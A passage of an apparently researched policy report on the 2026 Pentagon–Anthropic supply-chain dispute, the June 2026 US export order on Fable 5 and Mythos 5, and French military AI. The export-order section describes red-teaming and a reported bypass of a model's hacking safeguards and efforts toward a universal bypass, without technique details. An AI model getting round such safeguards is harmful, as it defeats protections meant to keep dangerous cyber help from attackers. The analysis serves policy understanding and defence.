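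The dispute became public in January and February 2026. Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the press quoted Hegseth saying he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

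Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with the company, including business unrelated to defence.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and that week the Pentagon told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Negotiations continued, however. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

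### The Pentagon's argument

Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide how the country uses force, and the law limits what they may order. A company's managers are not accountable to those voters. If the developer objects halfway through an operation, troops could lose a tool they depend on. Another developer might insist on different conditions, such as refusing to help defend a particular ally, and the public could not overrule it.

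Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to depart from one of the limits. Anthropic seems to have meant this as a concession, because it allowed for exceptions, but a commander with minutes to act would still face something close to a veto.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

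The Pentagon's argument is weakest on the two uses in dispute. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's conditions would have restricted the armed forces little in practice. The legal limits are also not fully independent of the Pentagon, which can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. An objection to a supplier's terms is a reason to buy from someone else, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, but it does not explain a ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company.

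### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because of concerns about reliability. Language models sometimes produce answers that their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. Unlike a bad summary, which an analyst can correct, a missile strike on the wrong building cannot be undone. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowledge of how Claude behaves and fails, and that he was not second-guessing military expertise.

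Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate. American agencies can, for example, buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. When analysts had to read such records one by one, the time this took limited what an agency could do with them. A model could combine them into profiles of millions of people. Each step might be lawful even though the result was mass surveillance, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it.

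Testers can measure reliability, and the Pentagon's directive already requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons. Anthropic knows its model best, but that does not mean it should make the final decision on whether a weapon works. Its objection about reliability will also no longer apply if models become reliable enough. The gap in surveillance law is a stronger argument for Anthropic's limits, but a condition in one company's contract is a poor way to fill it, because the Pentagon can switch to another model and Anthropic had no way to detect a breach.

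That last weakness also undermines the Pentagon's case, because a supplier that cannot see or stop the use of its product has little power over an operation. It can complain afterwards or refuse the next contract. The exception is when the supplier has trained the model to refuse a task by itself, a possibility that became important in court.

### The laws used and threatened

| Legal tool | Normal purpose | Role in the dispute |
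|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Making companies put government orders first when national defence requires it | Hegseth threatened to invoke it and then did not |
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Keeping suppliers out of sensitive military computer systems that an adversary might sabotage or spy on through them | First designation, which the California court struck down in August |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Protecting federal information technology from tampering, theft of data and similar supply-chain risks | Second designation, which the appeals court in Washington upheld in September |
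| Suspension and debarment | Barring a contractor from federal work, with notice and a chance to respond | The government did not use it |

The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national defence, while the designation implied that it was a danger. Both could be true, because an essential tool can be dangerous if someone the government distrusts controls it. But that would be a reason for the government to seek firmer control over Claude, and Hegseth went on to ban it.

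Congress passed the first supply-chain law in 2010, when it feared that the global trade in computer parts had left the Pentagon open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Congress passed the second law in 2018. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, which supports Anthropic, argues that this law favours reducing risks over banning suppliers outright. But the 2018 law defines risk more broadly than the first, and this decided the second case.

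### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws assign review to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August.

Lin started with the wording of the 2010 law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this as aimed at covert acts. A company that openly refuses a contract term is not acting covertly, and no evidence suggested that Anthropic would go on to sabotage a system in secret.

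The technical case for the designation had also failed. In a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. To update it, the company has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many other suppliers of defence software could do the same.

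The procedure was irregular too. Regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure would be enough, but he did not say which he had considered.

Finally, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused privately, and that Amodei had advocated AI safety for years without being punished. This argument is serious because the refusal and the publicity came at almost the same time. Lin rejected it partly because the two conditions had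 been in force for about two years without causing alarm. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, was more receptive to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk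 Label*.

On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", while the 2010 law requires an adversary. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, so whether the law applies depends on what Anthropic does, regardless of its motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Henderson thought the 2018 law required malicious intent as well.

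The two courts therefore did not contradict each other on the meaning of the statutes, but they disagreed about motive. The appeals court held that the government had reacted to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements. It also excused the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice, reasoning that notice would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

The judges in Washington also drew different conclusions from similar facts. According to Steptoe, they relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. Lin had considered what appear to be the same two incidents. In her account of the first, the researchers worked for a public health agency and were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. In her account of the second, an executive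 had questioned a military use of Claude in a conversation with a software supplier, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. These incidents are weak grounds for fearing a refusal in battle, though judges usually defer to the government on such predictions.

The majority's reasoning also applies to safety work. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* summarises the holding as covering the way Anthropic trains Claude, since that training could constrain operations even if the company does nothing further to the model. Training a model to refuse some requests is a common safeguard against misuse, so on this reading a safeguard can be a supply-chain risk if the Pentagon thinks it might interfere with operations. The court held only that the Pentagon had reasonably judged this model to be a risk, not that every such model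 is one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision appears to have come by early December.

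Until one does, the second designation stands. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat it as an active requirement. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the first designation and related orders to other agencies.

### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's wording for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it still prohibited mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve its own security-cleared staff. A few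 days later it added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

Two of those limits look much like Anthropic's but differ in who can change them. OpenAI tied its restriction on autonomous weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told the Lawfare podcast on 2 March that OpenAI might believe in good faith that such guidelines protected it, while the Pentagon was content because it could change them. In an internal memorandum that leaked to the press, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer. OpenAI's technical controls could give it more influence over use than Anthropic had, because Anthropic could not monitor Claude Gov. But the appeals court's reasoning would also apply to those controls if they blocked something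 the Pentagon wanted.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

Google had loosened its own limits a year earlier. In 2018, after staff protested against its work on Project Maven, the company promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead AI development. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that supports national security. Google replaced the pledge with a promise of human oversight, testing and respect for international law and human rights.

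No official had publicly threatened Google, so this is a clearer case than Anthropic's of a developer citing the race as a reason to drop a limit. The race may not have been the only reason, since the pledge also kept Google out of a growing market that its competitors were entering.

### The Air Force's order and Mythos

In mid-2026 the Air Force ordered its contractors to remove Anthropic's products, then suspended the order. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, kept testing Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for finding flaws in software.

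Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, about a month after the designation, having briefed senior officials beforehand. The court in California cited April news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos and that the White House budget office was drawing up rules for other agencies. On 17 April Amodei and White House officials discussed "opportunities for collaboration". In June the government put the later Mythos 5 under an export order.

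Part of this is consistent with the designation. An agency can test a model on a closed system without relying on it in battle, and a refusal during a test harms nobody. The NSA would also want to know what Mythos can do even if it never used the model, because foreign governments may soon have something similar. Michael's claim that Anthropic was a "hostile party" whose software might hide back doors is harder to explain. An agency that believed this would take a strange risk by letting the company's model search for security flaws in important software. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain it.

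The Air Force's change of course is weaker evidence. One designation was blocked and the other was in force, so its lawyers had reason to hesitate regardless of what its engineers thought of Claude. Removing Anthropic's products is also difficult in practice. Trade associations told the court that their members did not know which rules applied to products made with the help of Anthropic's tools. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, so suspending an order gives them real relief. Mondaq also reported that all Anthropic-related activity was due to end by 30 September, five days after the appeals court's ruling. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

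### Competition and the limits on use

The dispute had little visible connection to the race with China. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China in their posts of 27 February, and both complained that a company was trying to dictate to the armed forces. A government could insist on civilian authority over its suppliers even if it had no rivals. The connection to the race is Hegseth's January memorandum, in which he ordered the new contract wording as part of a programme to move faster than rivals. In April, the judges in Washington gave weight to the war then under way, which is also distinct from a race to build better models.

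Competition between suppliers did more to weaken the limits. Hegseth could do without Anthropic because other companies were willing to sign, and a developer that refuses alone mostly just loses the business. If several had insisted on the same two conditions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel the companies.

Claude's quality gave Anthropic some protection but did not protect its limits on use. The government allowed itself six months to stop using the model, kept negotiating after the designation and sought access to Mythos, but nothing suggests that it accepted either limit in return. In June it moved further from accepting them with the vendor rules in NSPM-11.

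The effect on safety is mostly indirect. The court record does not show that the Pentagon used Claude for mass surveillance or in a fully autonomous weapon, or that Anthropic's conditions prevented it from doing so. There is better evidence that a developer can be penalized for speaking openly about what models cannot do. Officials cited Anthropic's public statements against it in justifying the designation, and the company estimated that the measures, if enforced, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In a brief to the California court, 38 people working in AI warned that this would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that companies that build products on Anthropic's models are also exposed, so a developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms may lose customers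 uninvolved in the dispute.

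## The June 2026 export order on two AI models

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two finished AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the order 18 days later.

### From release to withdrawal

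Ten days before the export order, President Trump took a gentler approach in his executive order of 2 June, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which told agencies to set up a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access, S&P Global (2026) reported. Agencies had until August to create a formal process for assessing models' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

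Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with many more safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

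Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. It says none of them found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had then approved the release.

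Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person". The term covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's researchers. He cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. But he did not explain the evidence for this risk, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials had told the company that someone had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards.

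The two sides met almost daily after that. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, and to the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He wrote that he could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the order. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or if circumstances changed.

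### Treating access to a model as an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this section. The second, a regulation, lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security inform a company privately that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The Bureau had used such "is-informed" letters to block sales of AI chips.

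To apply these provisions to Anthropic, the Commerce Department took two legal steps that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel. It treated the model itself as controlled technology, and it treated use of the model over the internet as an export.

The Biden administration's diffusion framework had controlled only a model's parameters. It applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and exempted any that were less powerful than the best open-weight models, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). Because the threshold was published, a developer could work out in advance whether it needed a licence, whereas Lutnick's letter named two products and set no threshold.

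However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) had told a company that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and that the provider did not have to ask customers' nationality. The Bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended this reasoning to software that customers use in the cloud. Fable 5 also runs on the provider's servers, which keep its parameters and send users only its answers.

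Neither opinion exempted online services completely. In 2009 the Bureau said that providers would still need a licence if they knew their service would directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons. In 2014 it said that cloud use might involve an export of technology even if no software was exported. These exceptions could support controls on some uses of a model, but they are a weak basis for requiring a licence for every foreign user.

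Whether access to an AI model counts as an export depends largely on the meaning of "release". Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Bureau said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because the technology itself has to be revealed. The government could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release, since a user with enough of a model's answers can train a copy. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes recover source code from a compiled program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the compiled version as a release. The comparison is imperfect, because American agencies say that Chinese companies distil models on an industrial scale, while recovering source code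 is slow and difficult.

Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who supported Anthropic over the supply-chain designation, was more sympathetic to the government on the export order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the government's legal authority plausible. He suggests that a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use restricted tools, such as software for cyberattacks. That theory would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards did not stop them.

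The order's scope is harder to defend. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to Britons and Canadians as well. He could argue that Chinese users would evade a ban on China alone by using accounts in other countries, though they can use American accounts too.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows and asked the judge to vacate it. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and no ruling on the department's authority appears to have followed.

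Congress has not settled the matter. In January the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). Several lawyers take the bill as a sign that the Bureau lacked this power. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, and WilmerHale still described it as a proposal in November. The Bureau's November rule on rented compute covers chips and data centres. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also deleted the Biden-era control on model parameters. Developers therefore have no published rule on which models need a licence, although officials can still send another private letter.

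### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and their report alarmed the government. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the findings, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

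David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable. He also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that the company had refused. It is unclear how long Anthropic had to respond. The person close to the company told Reuters that the administration first made contact on the day of the order.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that were already known. It later tested this claim on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If these results are right, Chinese military intelligence would have gained nothing from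 the bypass that it could not get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but no official has published a contrary result.

There was other evidence that Fable 5's safeguards might fail more broadly. On launch day Xander Davies, who leads the team at Britain's AI Security Institute that attacks models to find weaknesses, announced "substantial progress" towards a universal bypass. This would have been far more serious than what Amazon found. Nobody has shown that his work influenced Lutnick. Anthropic said on 30 June that no one had yet found a universal bypass, but that someone probably would eventually because no developer can make a model fully resistant.

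Before the withdrawal, Anthropic and the government reviewed Amazon's evidence together, and Anthropic trained a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the government needed an emergency order.

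The new classifier may also have reduced the danger only slightly, because when it blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in the company's tests.

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because the industry had no agreed way to measure how bad a bypass is. Anthropic has started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposes four criteria:

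- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

If Anthropic's evidence is right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. A common scale would have made the two sides say which facts they disputed, though it would not have ended the argument, because they would still have disagreed about those facts.

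### What allies, firms and researchers lost

Users in allied countries lost access on the same terms as everyone else. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, said dozens of British hospitals and companies had been cut off overnight from a model they were using for vital research. The models had been out for only three days, so few projects can have depended on them, but the users had no warning. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, accepted that such models raise serious security concerns and said measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners". The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called the order a wake-up call and urged Europeans to back their own AI companies.

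Losing Mythos 5 hurt security teams more than losing Fable 5, which was designed to refuse much of their work. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. CEPA argues that the order hurt defenders and helped Chinese competitors. Defenders could still use Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so they lost only the advantage Mythos 5 had over those models. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners.

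Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products also had trouble. Legion called the model "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every internal tool that might send requests to either model and to check whether foreign staff could reach the models indirectly. The firm warned that future models might require the same checks.

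The order barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the models they had helped to build. Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 four days later. Rozenshtein pointed out that the ban might exclude some of the people needed to fix the reported problem. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would persuade Chinese-born researchers to leave American companies for China, though he offered no evidence that anyone had left.

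*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, mocking a government that wanted to sell advanced chips to China but ban Britain from using the best American models.

### Enforcing safety or rationing access

The order can be read as a case of military competition making AI safer. The government learned of a weakness, stopped the release, and let it resume after Anthropic strengthened the safeguard. The company also promised officials expanded early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and compute for government research. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other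 three. Fear of foreign spies gave officials a reason to intervene that general concern about AI risk had not given them.

But the order was poorly designed for safety. It restricted people by nationality, although an American criminal could exploit a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards as easily as a foreign spy. American criminals lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had gone only to trusted partners and was meant to have fewer safeguards, so the bypass revealed nothing new about that model. And the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

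Officials' comments suggest other motives too. Hegseth, who did not issue the order, celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. After the withdrawal, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). He seems to have meant loyalty to the country rather than alignment in the technical sense.

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Several would help show whether the government was enforcing safety or rationing access. The members asked whether only these models had the dangerous ability, whether the department had tested all models by the same standard, and what criteria it would use to restore access. They also requested the technical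 evaluations behind the order. The order would look like safety enforcement if those evaluations showed that bypassing Fable 5's safeguards gave attackers more help than GPT-5.5 did, and if other developers faced the same test. It would look like arbitrary control over who may use American AI if officials had no written standard or had never examined comparable models.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, answered some questions about the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments, but he did not describe its findings. The Bureau had not consulted other departments as it does for export licences, and he said it did not have to.

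The government's disclosures are better evidence that it was rationing access than that it was enforcing a safety standard. Officials may have had classified evidence of a greater danger, and the talks did lead to more testing. But officials have not shown that the models' safety improved enough between 12 June and 30 June to justify the shutdown.

### Staged release after the order

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. It had shown the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, limited the initial release to a small group of partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes these partners as government-approved, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government they were taking part. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" towards wider release in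 the coming weeks, and said such reviews were not sustainable.

OpenAI's staged release resembles the partial exemption for Mythos 5, but OpenAI received no known export order, and no reported bypass prompted the staging. These differences are some evidence that the government was reviewing powerful models generally and not just punishing Anthropic. They also mean officials could influence who received a new model without identifying a fault in it.

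The framework is still formally voluntary. When Representative Ami Bera asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that skips the review therefore risks a mandatory order, and there is no published standard for avoiding one.

This arrangement does not cover Chinese developers. Anyone can download Zhipu's open-weight model, even though it is good at building cyber exploits. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition.

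## France's military AI and other national models

France's armed forces ministry was already building AI it could run without American permission when the June 2026 order cut Europeans off from two American models. The ministry created a military AI agency in 2024, opened a classified supercomputer in 2025 and, at the end of that year, reached an agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops language models. France is a good test of the claim that a state cannot rely on models that others control. It is one of the few countries outside the United States and China with both its own language-model company and a classified computer to run that company's models, but it still depends on American firms for parts of what it has built.

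### AMIAD, Asgard and Mistral

Sébastien Lecornu, then France's armed forces minister, presented a strategy for defence AI in March 2024. That May he set up the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD), which answers directly to the minister. It had just over 100 staff at the start of 2025 and planned to reach 300 by the end of 2026, according to the ministry's *L'IA enjeux de défense*. The ministry wanted commanders to understand and decide faster than an adversary, and it wanted France to master the technology to avoid depending on other powers.

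By early 2025 the French defence ministry had counted more than 400 uses of AI, some in service and others only ideas. One system, DEMAIA, spots enemy vehicles in the video from an armoured vehicle's sights and alerts the crew. Another predicts where a small drone will be a moment later, so the gunner of a 20 mm cannon knows where to aim. The navy uses AI to sort underwater sounds for its acoustic analysts. Tools like these depend more on good recordings from French sensors than on a frontier model.

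The supercomputer, Asgard, is for data too sensitive to leave the control of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. In October 2024 the ministry awarded the contract to the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and the French telecoms company Orange. Asgard is at Mont-Valérien, a military site just outside Paris. It has no internet connection, and French citizens with security clearance maintain it, according to the ministry's *Le ministère des Armées et des Anciens combattants se dote de la...* (2024). It can process material marked "spécial France", which France does not share even with allies. Defence companies may also use the supercomputer.

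Asgard opened in September 2025. The ministry calls it the most powerful classified AI computer in Europe, but this is hard to verify because the ministry has not published the number or make of the chips and other countries do not list their classified machines. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* contrasts France's single site with the American mix of many military computing centres and classified commercial clouds. The American approach gives the Pentagon more capacity and a choice of vendors, while the French have tighter control and one place where industry can test software on real military recordings.

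AMIAD and Mistral signed a first protocol in early 2025. The framework agreement followed on 16 December, and the ministry announced it on 8 January 2026. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reported that it runs for three years at an undisclosed price. A framework agreement sets the terms on which customers can place orders, so it does not show how much anyone will buy. The possible customers include the armed forces, the atomic energy commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

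Mistral will run its models on French infrastructure and fine-tune them (train them further) on defence data, according to Defense Mirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems*. Neither side has published a list of uses. Army Recognition infers from the company's products that staff will summarise orders, translate manuals and search maintenance records, much as Pentagon staff do on GenAI.mil. The partners also plan work closer to the battlefield. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) mentions joint work on robotics, automation and embedded systems (software that runs on board a vehicle or weapon).

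### How much France spends

The chair of a French National Assembly hearing said in January 2025 that France plans to spend more than €2 billion on defence AI by 2030. The armed forces ministry budgeted €400 million for 2026, a third more than the year before, according to *Audition de la MINARM* (2025), a summary of a budget hearing written by ANOCR, an association of retired career officers. Army Recognition puts the 2024 figure at €130 million and says it was due to double by 2030, when the current military spending law ends. The 2026 budget is already triple the 2024 figure, so either France has sped up its spending or the two figures count different things.

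The Pentagon requested $46 billion for AI infrastructure in a single year, about 100 times the French budget for all military AI. Under one disclosed French contract, Airbus will receive up to €50 million to build AI into weapons, communications and cybersecurity systems that French forces already use (Airbus, 2025).

The best public measure of France's compute is a civilian machine, the Jean Zay research supercomputer. France added 1,456 Nvidia H100s to it in 2025, according to GENCI's *2025 année charnière*. That is about 1 per cent of the 150,000 chips of similar power that the US government cleared for Tencent. It is enough to adapt large models and train small ones, but far from enough to train a frontier model.

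### What France could lose, layer by layer

In the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Bertrand Rondepierre our sovereignty terms AI means mastering technologies*, AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, defines sovereignty in AI as mastery of the technologies. A country can master some layers of an AI system and buy others. The table gives estimates of how losing access to each layer would affect the French armed forces.

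| Layer | France's position | Who could cut it off | When it would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Almost certainly American designs, made in Asia | The US government, through export controls | At the next expansion or replacement, in a few years |
| Data centre | On a French military site, with cleared French maintenance staff | HPE, by withholding parts and technical support | Within months if spare parts ran short |
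| System and cloud software | Isolated from outside clouds, but probably reliant on the chipmaker's drivers and tools | The chipmaker or HPE, by ending updates | Within months, mainly for security fixes and new models |
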